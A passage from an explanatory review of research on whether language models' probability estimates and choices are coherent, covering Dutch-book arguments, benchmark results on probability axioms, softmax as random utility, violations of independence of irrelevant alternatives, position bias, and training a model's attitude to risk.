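5. For some related questions, asked in separate conversations, the model's figures will therefore violate the probability axioms, and a bookmaker can construct a Dutch book from them.

His example has two events, A and B, that cannot both happen, and three hypotheses about their probabilities. Each hypothesis is coherent because the probability it assigns to "A or B" is the sum of those it assigns to A and to B.

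| | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Hypothesis 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Likeliest answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

The three hypotheses give three different probabilities for A and three different probabilities for B, so the most likely answer in each case comes from the first hypothesis, which has a weight of 0.4. The model therefore gives 30% for A and 40% for B. For "A or B", the other two hypotheses both give 30%, and their combined weight is 0.6, so the model gives 30%. That figure should be 70%, the sum of the first two.

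Goldstein turns the answers into bets by imagining a casino that asks the model for the price at which it would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays $100 if an event happens. The model buys a ticket on A for $30 and one on B for $40, and sells the casino a ticket on "A or B" for $30. If either event happens, the model collects $100 and pays out $100. If neither happens, no ticket pays, so the model loses $40 in every case.

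A person unsure which hypothesis gave the true chances would answer with the weighted average, and the averages in the last row are coherent. A model that has learned only to predict these claims cannot do the same, because the answer "21%" does not appear in the text under any of the hypotheses.

Some philosophers think it is acceptable to assert one's best guess on each question even if the guesses conflict. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 on A, 0.4 on B and 0.8 on "A or B", its best guesses are no, no and yes. Goldstein leaves that dispute open, but he thinks nobody would defend the same pattern in actions.

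### From statements to choices

In the second half of the argument, the model receives prompts that name two of three actions and has to say which it would prefer to perform. It now assigns probabilities to rankings of the actions, such as 0.4 to A > B > C and 0.2 each to B > C > A, C > A > B and C > B > A. Summing the probabilities of the relevant rankings gives 0.6 for A over B, 0.6 for B over C, and 0.6 for C over A. A model that always gives the likeliest answer therefore has intransitive preferences, and someone could charge it a small fee for each swap. The dice in the previous section produced the same kind of cycle.

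If a model samples its answers, two rankings of three options can produce a cycle, but only if they differ by more than swapping two adjacent options. Goldstein's claim that two rankings are enough is therefore too strong. A model that samples between tea > coffee > cocoa and coffee > tea > cocoa always puts cocoa last, so its answers to the three questions cannot form a cycle. They can form one if it samples between tea > coffee > cocoa and cocoa > tea > coffee.

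He traces the problem to a difference between probability and value. If events A and B are incompatible, the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their probabilities, but its expected value is a weighted average of their values, so it lies between the two. An agent ranks actions by expected value, whereas a next-word predictor ranks descriptions of actions by how likely they are to follow the prompt. He holds that the second ranking cannot substitute for the first.

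From this Goldstein concludes that language models may not have beliefs and desires. On one influential view, a system has beliefs and desires if they best explain what it does. People make inconsistent choices too, but psychologists can explain these as noise or as particular biases that interfere with underlying preferences. But Goldstein thinks a language model's token probabilities always explain its outputs better than beliefs and desires would. He allows that a model's internal vectors might encode coherent probabilities, but he denies that these would be beliefs, because they don't combine with desires to produce actions.

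He also considers a model with an inner agent whose real beliefs and desires steer the model's token probabilities. He says even this model would give the casino incoherent answers. But that doesn't follow if the inner agent can put almost all the probability on one coherent price for each ticket. The loss depends on the fourth premise, that the model stays uncertain about which figure comes next.

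### When the conclusion follows

Goldstein describes incoherence as guaranteed in his abstract, but his proof relies on further conditions. If one hypothesis has more than half of the weight, the most likely answer to every question comes from that hypothesis, and the answers are coherent. If no hypothesis has a majority, incoherence still depends on which questions the hypotheses agree on. Suppose hypothesis 3 gives B 15% instead of 10%, which raises its probability for "A or B" to 35%. The three hypotheses now disagree on "A or B" as well, the most likely answer is 70%, and the casino makes no money.

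Goldstein replies to cases like this one with a further prompt, which asks whether the chance of "A or B" is either 30% or 35%. The model answers yes, since hypotheses 2 and 3 together have a weight of 0.6. That answer contradicts the 30% and 40% it gives for A and B. So someone with enough freedom to choose the questions can still find a contradiction, but this doesn't show that the figures for a given set of questions are incoherent.

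The way of getting from the distribution to a single figure also matters. Let w_k be the weight of author k and P_k(A) the probability that this author gives to A. If every author is coherent and A and B are incompatible, then

$$\sum_k w_k P_k(A\text{ or }B)=\sum_k w_k P_k(A)+\sum_k w_k P_k(B)$$

so the averages are coherent too, provided the weights are the same for every question. A user with access to the logits can read off the probability of each possible figure and compute this average, even though the model would never write it. Averaging a large number of sampled answers gives nearly the same result.

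In the rain example, picking the likeliest answer is not enough to cause the loss. Suppose 60% of authors give rain a 70% chance and dry weather a 30% chance, and the rest give rain 60% and dry weather 40%. If the model gives the authors the same weights for both questions, its likeliest answers are 70% and 30%, which add up to 100%. The averages, 66% and 34%, do too. Barring ties, the likeliest answers add up to 100% whenever each author's two answers do and the weights stay fixed, because each answer about rain is then as likely as the matching answer about dry weather.

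There are three ways to get a mismatch:

- The model samples. It then draws the two answers from different groups of authors 48% of the time, and the total is 110% or 90%.
- The wording shifts the weights. People who write about the chance of dry weather may be a different crowd from people who write about the chance of rain. If the second group writes 60% of the texts about dry weather, the likeliest answers are 70% and 40%. Averaging no longer solves the problem, because the averages are 66% and 36%.
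- The authors are incoherent themselves, and a good predictor reproduces their figures.

Shifting weights violate semantic coherence, the third premise. Goldstein defends that premise as an ideal but cites evidence that models fall short of it. A model trained on the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" could not name the first woman in space when asked, although larger models failed in this way less often.

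In principle, a model could also use semantic incoherence to make its answers consistent. If it had settled on "no" for both A and B, it could give "no" a probability of 1 for "A or B". Goldstein replies that this makes its predictions of text worse, since people who accept A generally accept "A or B" too. Training on prediction would therefore discourage this.

### Coherent as a predictor

An ideal predictor can state inconsistent probabilities of rain and still have a utility function. Suppose a forecast q has utility log q(x) when the text continues with x. The forecast that matches the frequencies in the data then has the highest expected utility, just as it has the lowest expected training loss. So an ideal predictor behaves as if it maximised expected utility, but this utility function assigns values to its forecasts given a prompt, not to states of the world. For example, it would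 continue a story about a trader who gets rich as accurately as one about a trader who goes broke.

On this view, a preference cycle is harmless. A model may answer A when the prompt offers A and B, B when it offers B and C, and C when it offers C and A. These are three outputs for three different prompts, and one function can rank each output highest for its own prompt. An agent with cyclic preferences over outcomes could become coherent in the same way, by replacing them with preferences about how it behaves under given conditions. This may be the simplest way for a trained predictor to become coherent, because nearly everything it has learned is already conditional on the input. A person would find it much harder, since people care about outcomes.

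Any system is coherent in this sense, because whatever it does in response to each prompt, some function ranks that response highest. Calling a system coherent therefore doesn't rule out any combination of responses to different prompts. This kind of coherence also doesn't prevent losses, since the casino collects its $40 even from a model that is a perfect predictor. If models competed for resources, those with consistent preferences over outcomes would keep more of them.

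### What post-training and calculation change

In a footnote, Goldstein calls post-training irrelevant because a post-trained model still picks words from a distribution. That protects his first premise but not his fourth. He argues that a model stays uncertain because varied training texts reward varied predictions and because developers often add a penalty for extreme ones. Both reasons concern learning to predict text, but training that rewards a correct answer can push nearly all the probability onto one number.

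Something like this seems to have happened in GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked it for the probability of various movements in share prices, repeating each question five times in separate sessions. At temperature 1, 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs, but the model's figures were still incoherent. In one of the worst cases, it gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two incompatible ranges for the next day's return, and 0.8167 to the two ranges combined, instead of their sum, 0.7833. If a model is nearly certain to write each of these figures, its answers cannot come from a mixture of coherent hypotheses, so the incoherence has a different source from the one in Goldstein's argument.

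Post-training doesn't reliably remove incoherence. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) tested sixteen models on 60 short scenarios, such as a student preparing for an exam. One prompt asked for the probability of success and another for the probability of failure, so the two answers should total 100%. The average total was 4.2 to 16.6 points too high for fourteen models, 5.1 points too low for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and 7.7 points too low for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Cho and Koshiyama call a high total optimism, but a model that overestimated only the chance of failure would also have a high total, so the total is better evidence of incoherence than of optimism.

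They also compared eleven pretrained models with their post-trained versions. Post-training moved the average total from 116.1 to 99.9 in Qwen3-14B and from 96.9 to 112.2 in Llama-3.1-70B. It moved the total closer to 100 in five of the eleven pairs and further away in six. Some of the pretrained models often failed to answer in the required format, which makes their averages less reliable. An average close to 100 can also hide large errors that cancel out.

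Calculation has a clearer effect. If a prompt states that a university admits 25% of applicants, only one answer is plausible, so the model has no competing hypotheses. Cho and Koshiyama included fifteen items like this, with a known probability, and every model's average total was exactly right.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, looked at harder calculations, using the law of total probability:

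$$P(X)=\sum_z P(z)\,P(X\mid z)$$

Here X is the event in question and z is a hidden fact that the model has to infer. In one item, several news sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and a table shows how often each source has been right before. The model answers separate prompts about the probability that the plant closes, the probability that a newspaper called the Vigoum Gazette is a careful source, and the probability of closure in each case, if the Gazette is careful and if it is careless. The correct answers are 25.8% that the Gazette is careful, 11.4% that the plant closes if it is, and 37.4% that the plant closes if it is not. The overall probability of closure must then be 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or 30.7%.

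Potash compared each model's direct answer with the answer implied by its other figures. The average gap was only 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. All seven models had gaps close to zero on the simpler items that stated every number. The gaps were largest when the prompt gave only verbal descriptions such as "usually" and the claim had several parts that all had to be true. On those items, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 had average gaps equivalent to roughly 15 to 20 percentage points near even odds. Stating the numbers helped with these claims too, but Haiku still had a gap of about 9 points, so a model can have all the numbers it needs and still calculate incorrectly.

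A few items asked about interventions, such as what fraction of batteries would keep their capacity if someone charged all of them slowly. On one item, DeepSeek V4-Pro answered 0.6735, which is the fraction among batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly. The correct answer was 0.605, which followed from DeepSeek's own answers to the component questions. The model had treated the choice to charge slowly as evidence about the battery, much like the deluded player in the game with the boxes.

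Potash also asked some questions in three different wordings, to separate inconsistencies that vary with the wording from those that persist. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging over several wordings would remove much of its incoherence. Averaging would not remove Gemini's gaps, because they persisted across wordings, and no single correction would fix them, because they differed from item to item.

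### Conjunctions and stronger evidence

Cho and Koshiyama ran two further tests on five models. The first concerns conjunctions: the probability that A and B are both true cannot be higher than the probability that A is true. Breaking this rule is costly. Suppose a model gives 50% to a student passing with honours and 40% to the same student passing at all. It will pay 50 cents for a $1 ticket on the first and sell a $1 ticket on the second for 40 cents. It loses 10 cents if both tickets pay or neither does, and $1.10 if the student passes without honours. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) gives the general formula. With q as the stated probabilities and 1 as an indicator that equals one when the event happens and zero otherwise, the payoff is

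$$(\mathbf 1_{A\text{ and }B}-\mathbf 1_A)+q_A-q_{A\text{ and }B}\;\le\;q_A-q_{A\text{ and }B}\;<\;0$$

The first bracket is never positive, because A happens whenever A and B both do.

The second test, called dose-response, strengthens the evidence in four steps and checks whether the estimates move in the right direction. For example, the series might describe a student who has revised for one, two, three and then four weeks. A reversal occurs when the estimated probability of passing falls as the weeks increase.

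| Model | Conjunction errors | Dose-response reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 3 | 0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 29.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5% | 29.3% |
| Mistral Large | 10% | 27.8% |

The rates above are for English. In ten languages, three of the models had conjunction errors of 0% to 15% and reversals of 26% to 47%. Cho and Koshiyama suggest that post-training corrects violations of a single-step rule more easily than violations of a rule that must hold along a whole series. The conjunction test used only ten sets of statements, so the differences between models come from very few answers.

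Although the paper groups both tests under the probability axioms, only the conjunction rule follows from them. The axioms don't require students who revise more to be more likely to pass. That is a fact about exams, and a model whose estimates fell with more revision could still be coherent. A reversal also involves two students with different histories, so a bookmaker cannot combine the two estimates into a sure profit. The reversals do show that the estimates respond unreliably to evidence. Randomly ordered estimates would reverse about half the time, so a rate of 30% is not especially good. But the rate doesn't measure the size of the reversals, and many could be small fluctuations between similar cases.

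Andrews and Sarkar measured coherence more fully, by computing the largest profit that a bookmaker could guarantee from all of a model's answers together. They divided the next day's return on a share into four ranges and asked about all 14 events that these ranges can form, apart from the certain and the impossible one. If p_i is the model's probability for event i, b_i the bookmaker's stake on it, and M_ij equals 1 when outcome j makes event i true and 0 otherwise, the guaranteed profit per dollar staked is

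$$\ell_\infty(p)=\max_{\sum_i|b_i|\le 1}\;\min_j\;\sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij}-p_i)$$

A negative stake means that the bookmaker sells the ticket. In the rain example, the bookmaker does best by selling half a ticket on each outcome, for a profit of 5 cents. The measure also equals the smallest change that would make the probabilities coherent, where the size of a change is the largest adjustment to any single probability. Lowering 70% and 40% to 65% and 35% changes each by 5 points. Andrews's *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes using this approach to train models as well as to test them.

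Among fifteen models, the average profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The more coherent models were generally also more accurate, but accuracy varied far less.

Small changes to the prompt had large effects on the coherence of GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts. Listing how often past returns had fallen in each range improved coherence. Telling the model to count those returns and then adjust the result by judgement made coherence much worse, as did irrelevant remarks, even that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning. One of the most harmful remarks was that the person knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%. If such a remark pulls every answer towards 70%, the probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to more than 100%. The model then gives more weight to authors who expect the event in one prompt and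 to authors who doubt it in the other.

When Andrews and Sarkar put the 14 questions in a single prompt, nearly all of the incoherence disappeared, and what remained was about the size of a rounding error. Goldstein accepts that his argument doesn't apply to this case. If a conversation already contains 30% for A and 40% for B, the only plausible continuation for "A or B" is 70%, given a model that has learned the probability axioms. He suggests that any coherent agent may therefore belong to the conversation, not to the underlying model, and end when the conversation does. People who ask a model for forecasts usually ask about one event at a time, so they get the less coherent figures.

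## The output layer as a model of random choice

A model that has to answer A or B chooses with the softmax, a formula economists also use to describe people's choices. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) traces the formula to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce's 1959 theory of choice and the economist Daniel McFadden's 1974 work on random utility. In a random utility model, the agent always picks the option with the highest utility, but the utilities vary at random from one choice to the next. A language model fits this description only within a single prompt, where researchers can read the utilities directly from its logits instead of inferring them from choices, as they must with people.

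### From the softmax to random utility

To turn softmax sampling into a random utility model, add noise to every logit and take the token with the highest total:

$$U_i = u_i(x) + \tau\,\varepsilon_i$$

As before, u_i(x) is the logit of token i and τ is the temperature. The noise terms ε_i are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, so each is at most z with probability exp(−e^(−z)).

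Suppose the logits of A and B are 2 and 1, and the random noise is 0.3 for A and 1.9 for B. At temperature 1 the totals are 2.3 and 2.9, so the model answers B. At temperature 0.5 the noise is halved, so the totals are 2.15 and 1.95, and the model answers A.

Buchanan and Foster prove that this procedure picks each token with its softmax probability. If the noise on token i is z, then i wins when every other token j has noise below z + (u_i − u_j)/τ. Because the draws are independent, the probability of this is a product:

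$$\prod_{j\neq i}\exp\!\left(-e^{-z}\,e^{(u_j-u_i)/\tau}\right)$$

To allow for every possible z, multiply this product by the Gumbel density, e^(−z) exp(−e^(−z)), and integrate. The density's second factor is just what the product would contain for j = i, so the exponents combine into one sum over the whole vocabulary. With the substitution t = e^(−z),

$$P(i)=\int_0^\infty e^{-K_i t}\,dt=\frac{1}{K_i},\qquad K_i=\sum_{j\in V}e^{(u_j-u_i)/\tau}$$

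Multiplying the top and bottom of 1/K_i by exp(u_i/τ) gives the softmax.

According to *DiFR* (2025), most software that runs trained models picks tokens by adding Gumbel noise to the logits, because this is efficient on graphics processors. The other standard method, which *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) calls inverse transform sampling, lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and draws one random point. It adds no noise to the logits, but each token has the same chance of being picked as under the first method. The random utility model therefore gives the right probabilities for both methods, but this doesn't show that anything inside the network fluctuates. The randomness comes from a random number generator that runs after the network has computed the logits.

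### What holds within one prompt

Within one prompt, the ranking of tokens is always transitive, whether it goes by the logits or by the noisy totals. The odds are just as orderly, because the sum in the softmax cancels when one probability is divided by another:

$$\frac{P(A\mid x)}{P(B\mid x)}=\exp\!\left(\frac{u_A(x)-u_B(x)}{\tau}\right)$$

The odds of A over B depend only on the logits of A and B. Odds also multiply along a chain, so if A is twice as likely as B, and B is three times as likely as C, A is six times as likely as C.

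Luce made constant odds the basis of his theory. He gave each option a positive strength and set its probability to its share of the total strength on the menu. In the softmax, the strength of token i is exp(u_i/τ). *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) states his choice axiom as a two-step rule. The probability of picking A from a menu equals the probability that the pick falls in a smaller set containing A, times the probability of picking A from that set alone. Suppose a model picks A 60% of the time, B 20% and C 20%. It then picks A or B 80% of the time, so it must pick A 75% of the time when only A and B are available. The odds of A over B are three to one on both menus, as IIA requires.

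A language model satisfies this axiom when the decoder removes an option after the network has computed its logits. Setting the logit of C to minus infinity reduces its probability to zero and raises the other tokens' probabilities by the same factor, so the odds between them don't change. Some common decoding settings work this way, such as top-k filtering, which keeps only the k highest logits.

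Any list of positive probabilities satisfies Luce's rule on its own menu, since each option's strength can be set equal to its probability. Satisfying the rule is therefore informative about an agent only if the same strengths also predict its choices from other menus.

Since an exponential is never zero, completeness stays below 100% at any positive temperature unless the decoder blocks tokens that are off the menu. The shortfall can be large because there are so many of these tokens. Suppose A and B have logits of 2 and 1, and 100,000 other tokens have logits of −15. The model answers A or B 99.7% of the time at temperature 1, but only about 7% of the time at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, completeness approaches 100% if the highest logit belongs to an option on the menu, and 0% if it doesn't.

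### A new menu is a new prompt

A user who wants to offer a third option has to describe it in the prompt. The model then reads a different text and computes all its logits again. In the basic transformer design, the logit of "A" is the product of a fixed list of numbers, w_A, and the vector h(x) that the network computes at the end of the prompt. The log-odds of A over B are therefore

$$\ln\frac{P(A\mid x)}{P(B\mid x)}=\frac{(w_A-w_B)\cdot h(x)}{\tau}$$

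Attention lets information about option C affect h(x). The odds between A and B stay the same only if the resulting change in h(x) has no component along w_A − w_B. The architecture doesn't ensure this, so the model can learn either to ignore C or to take it into account.

With logits of 2.0 for A and 1.0 for B, as before, the odds are 2.72 to 1. If adding a poor option C to the prompt moves the logits of A and B to 1.6 and 1.2, the gap shrinks to 0.4 and the odds fall to 1.49 to 1. If C has a logit of −1, it gets only 4% of the picks, but A's share drops from 73% to 57%. If the odds had stayed constant, A's share would have dropped only to 70%.

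Buchanan and Foster turn such a shift into an index between 0 and 1. If D is the change in the log-odds, the index is

$$I=\frac{2}{1+e^{|D|}}$$

Here D is 0.6 and the index is 0.71. An index of I means that the odds changed by a factor of 2/I − 1, so an index of 0.71 corresponds to a factor of 1.8, an index of 0.5 to a factor of 3, and an index of 0.1 to a factor of 19.

### Twelve models choose portfolios

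Buchanan and Foster gave twelve models menus of two portfolios, with expected returns between 2% and 18% and standard deviations between 10% and 55%. Each model answered with one token at temperature 1, without reasoning in writing first. Buchanan and Foster read the logits directly for the seven open-weight models and estimated the odds for the OpenAI and Anthropic models from 20 to 50 answers per prompt. They also presented each menu with the two portfolios' labels, A and B, swapped.

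They scored six properties: completeness, transitivity, reflexivity, continuity, monotonicity and independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). In the IIA test, the added portfolio was worse than both others. The transitivity score is how often a model that ranked a over b and b over c also ranked a over c. Reflexivity requires even odds when both labels describe the same portfolio, and its index converts to odds in the same way as the IIA index. Monotonicity requires the model to favour a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk.

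Monotonicity and continuity were 1.000 for all twelve models. Completeness was at least 0.9 for all but Llama 3.1 70B, which gave a quarter of its probability to tokens that were not on the menu. The other scores varied more:

| Model | Reflexivity | Transitivity | IIA | Factor by which the odds changed | Risk aversion β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 | 1.2 | 0.009 |
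| Ministral 3 8B | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 | 1.4 | 0.011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 | 1.5 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 | 1.6 | 0.005 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 | 2.1 | 0.003 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 | 2.4 | 0.004 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 | 3.0 | 0.005 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 | 3.0 | 0.004 |
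| Gemma 2 9B | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 | 5.1 | 0.008 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 | 5.2 | 0.003 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 | 5.6 | 0.007 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 | 15.4 | 0.004 |

Each factor in the table is converted from a model's average IIA score, so it indicates the typical size of a shift, not the shift on any particular menu.

The transitivity scores are good. The lowest is 0.857, for Claude Haiku 4.5, while a model that answered each pair at random would agree with the implied ranking half the time. Some of Haiku's cycles may be sampling error, because 25 answers per prompt can't reliably show which of two nearly equal portfolios a model favours. The continuity score is weaker evidence, because it requires only that the model's preference switch somewhere along the path from a worse portfolio to a better one. A model that jumped from strong dislike to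 strong preference in one step would still pass.

Sampling error also lowers the IIA scores of the OpenAI and Anthropic models. Even if a model's true odds were even and never changed, fifty answers to each of two prompts would give log-odds that differ by about 0.3 on average, and an index of about 0.85. Averaging over mirrored menus reduces this error, and lopsided odds increase it. Noise alone probably doesn't explain the scores of around 0.3 to 0.6, but the open-weight models' scores are more trustworthy because they come from exact logits.

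Even those are hard to compare between models, because the index depends on the size of the logits. Buchanan and Foster estimate that one percentage point of extra expected return corresponds to 1.48 logits for Gemma 4 31B and 0.039 logits for Llama 3.1 8B. Dividing each model's typical shift by these values shows that adding a poor third portfolio affects Gemma's choice about as much as a difference of 1.8 percentage points in expected return, and Llama's about as much as 4 points. By this rough measure, Gemma is the most stable of the seven open-weight models, although it has the lowest IIA score. Which measure matters depends on the use. Someone who reads the model's probabilities as confidence will notice Gemma's shifts more, but Llama's shifts correspond to larger mistakes about a portfolio's value.

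### How much position bias can explain

Nine of the twelve models have a reflexivity score below 0.1. Qwen 3 14B scores 0.001, which means it favoured one label by about 2,000 to 1 when A and B were the same portfolio. Buchanan and Foster report that the IIA and reflexivity scores are strongly correlated, and they suggest that the same sensitivity to position causes both failures.

Their figures only weakly support this. No model in the table is more biased than Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, yet it has one of the better IIA scores. Gemma 2 9B is among the least biased but has one of the worst IIA scores. Across the twelve models, the correlation between the two scores is only about 0.24.

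A fixed bonus for one position can't be the cause, because the mirrored menus cancel it. Let c be the log-odds due to the portfolios themselves and b the bonus for the label A. The log-odds of A over B are c + b in the original menu and −c + b in the mirrored one. Half the difference is

$$\tfrac12\big[(c+b)-(-c+b)\big]=c$$

Buchanan and Foster used this corrected value for every score except completeness and reflexivity, and applied an equivalent correction to menus of three. Position could still affect the scores less directly, for example if the model gave more weight to the risk of whichever portfolio came first, or processed a list of three differently from a list of two.

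The position bias varies with the menu, so it is not a fixed bonus. On the menus used to estimate risk attitudes, Qwen 3 14B favoured the first portfolio by only about 4 to 1 on average, compared with 2,000 to 1 when the portfolios were identical. Qwen 3 8B favoured the first position on those menus but the second position on randomly chosen ones.

The paper's main text says that position bias has no economic consequence because it affects models' choices only when the portfolios are identical. An appendix contradicts this. It reports how often the seven open-weight models picked the same position in both orderings of a menu, regardless of which portfolio was there. They never did so in the 1,260 cases where one portfolio was clearly better, but they did in 42% of cases where the two portfolios were about equally good by the model's own estimated utility. They also did so in 14% of cases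 where a higher return came with higher risk, so the order of the list decided a real tradeoff in those cases.

### Adding options in other tasks

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested Jev, a commercial model with very little position bias that reads a text and a list of labels and returns a probability for each label without generating text. They gave Jev customer messages to sort by topic and measured the log-odds between the correct label and the strongest wrong one, averaging over different label orders and correcting for random variation between runs.

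Every kind of added label changed the odds. An unrelated news topic that took at most 0.1% of the probability shifted the log-odds by 0.20 to 0.23, and a paraphrase of the wrong label shifted them by 0.43 to 0.52. Long lists had larger effects. With 255 labels, most of them unrelated to the task, the typical shift in log-odds was 1.02, which is a factor of 2.8 in the odds.

Two smaller models were also compared. Kev-4B scores each label separately and then converts the scores into shares, so it is close to Luce's rule by design. Adding a label shifted its log-odds by only 0.01 to 0.03. The shift was 0.70 to 1.10 for Qwen3.5-4B-Base, which read all the labels in one prompt as a chatbot would. This difference would be expected if the violations arise because the model reads the options together, though the two models also differ in other ways.

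Scoring each label separately can lower accuracy, because it leaves out information that a model can use when it compares the options. Rajput and colleagues asked Jev a yes-or-no question about each label and took the label with the highest probability of "yes". The odds hardly changed, but accuracy fell by 8.7 percentage points. With 128 labels, accuracy was 69%, compared with 85% when Jev chose from the list.

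Violating IIA is reasonable when the new option is a near-copy of an old one, like the tangerine beside the clementine. When Rajput and colleagues added a paraphrase of the wrong label, Luce's rule implied that the correct label should fall from 66% to 49%, because the wrong answer was now listed twice. A sensible chooser would leave the correct label at 66% and split the remaining 34% between the two wordings. The correct label fell only to 64%, so Jev violated IIA in a reasonable direction, mostly treating the paraphrase as the same answer, though the paraphrase got about a third of the wrong answer's share rather than half. The portfolio violations can't be justified this way, because the added portfolio was worse than both of the others and wasn't a copy of either. They also don't fit the *attraction effect*, a well-known bias in people, which *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025)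 defines as requiring a decoy that is clearly worse than one option but not the other.

Some violations come from averaging over prompts. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, asked language models to pick the best of three answers, two of which came from closely related models. The near-copy took votes mainly from its relative, but the effect was smaller within a single prompt and clear for only two of the four judges. Averaging can produce this pattern even if the judge follows Luce's rule on every prompt. Suppose a judge favours A over B by 9 to 1 on half the prompts and B over A by 9 to 1 on the rest, so each wins half the time overall. If an equally strong copy of B is added to the menu, A wins 82% of the time on the first half and 5% on the second. A then averages 44% and B averages 28%. The overall odds of A against B rise from even to 1.5 to 1, although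 the odds on each prompt stay the same. Buchanan and Foster compared odds menu by menu, so averaging does not explain their result.

So far, a violation has meant any change in the odds, but the economist Amartya Sen proposed conditions on the choices themselves. His contraction condition (α) requires that an option chosen from a large menu also be chosen from any smaller menu that contains it. In the worked example, a model at near-zero temperature picks A from both menus, so it satisfies contraction even though the odds changed. It would violate the condition only if adding C reversed the order of A and B. Sen's expansion condition (β) concerns ties. If two options are both acceptable choices from a small menu, then either both or neither must be acceptable in any larger menu that contains it.

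In *Do LLM Recommenders Obey Preference Axioms?*, Upadhyay tested these conditions by having four small open-weight models recommend films in scenarios from MovieLens-100K, a collection of film ratings.

| Condition | Violation rate across the four models |
|---|---|
| Transitivity | 5–13% |
| IIA | 30–59% |
| Contraction (α) | 37–65% |
| Expansion (β) | 4–6% |

Random answers to three pairwise questions would form a cycle 25% of the time, so the models did much better than chance on transitivity. The contraction failures matter more to a user than a shift in odds, since they change which film the model recommends. The low failure rate for expansion is harder to interpret, because the condition cannot be violated when a model names a single best film.

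As in the portfolio study, choices between two options were fairly consistent, and most of the inconsistency came from larger menus. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) found a related pattern in an open model that classifies text in a single pass. In 22% to 38% of the cases where the model picked a wrong label from the full list, the correct label had beaten every other label in separate pairwise questions. Long lists can also shift choices towards the options near the top. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) observed this in several language models, even when the options were numbered in reverse.

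### Measuring and changing an attitude to risk

Because the ranking of pairs was so consistent, Buchanan and Foster could estimate how each model trades return against risk. They assumed that a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in percent, has the utility

$$V=\mu-\beta(\sigma^2+\mu^2)$$

and that the log-odds between two portfolios are κ times the difference in V. A positive β means the model is averse to risk, and a larger κ means it follows its utility more strictly. The estimates of β were positive for all twelve models and ranged from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B.

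For example, an agent with a β below 0.0066 prefers a portfolio with a return of 12% and a standard deviation of 30% to one with a return of 6% and a standard deviation of 10%. The estimates therefore imply that Qwen 3 8B favours the riskier portfolio by 2.7 to 1, while Ministral favours the safer one by 1.5 to 1. The formula explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the logits of the open-weight models.

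The estimates depend on how the choices are presented, however. When Buchanan and Foster presented the same portfolios in a more compact format, the estimate for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002, which is close to indifference to risk. This drop is larger than the gap between the most and least risk-averse of the twelve models under the original wording. Ministral's estimate fell to 0.0043 under both alternative wordings. Estimates for the two Gemma 4 and Llama 70B models changed much less, at least in the compact format.

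They then trained Llama 3.1 8B to have a chosen attitude to risk. For each training menu, they computed the log-odds implied by the target utility and adjusted the model's parameters to bring its logit gap closer to that value. Extra loss terms penalised position bias, answers that were not on the menu, and changes in the odds when a poor third portfolio was added. They trained two versions, one with a target β of 0.0001 and the other with 0.0045.

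On menus that were not in the training data, the estimates were 0.000087 and 0.004560. The paper says that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but when calculated from its standard errors, the intervals narrowly exclude them, by margins too small to matter in practice. In the example above, the odds of choosing the riskier portfolio would be about 375 to 1 for the nearly risk-neutral version and about 4 to 1 for the more cautious version.

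The training runs also provide the clearest evidence on position bias. An earlier version with a target of 0.0045, trained without the full set of additional terms, had a reflexivity score of 0.997 but an IIA score of only 0.587. So a model can treat identical portfolios almost equally and still change its odds between two portfolios when a third is added. With the full set, the IIA score rose to 0.800, and the nearly risk-neutral version reached 0.948. The scale of the logits also mattered. When Buchanan and Foster trained the nearly risk-neutral version with a κ of 4 instead of 1, its reflexivity score stayed above 0.99 but its IIA score fell to 0.496. Multiplying every logit by four would have lowered the IIA score only to about 0.8.

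These results show that training can make a model keep its odds constant, but the model was trained on the same kind of menu it was tested on, with a third portfolio worse than the other two. Buchanan and Foster did not test whether the new attitude to risk or the greater stability carried over to decisions other than choosing portfolios.

### Answers longer than one token

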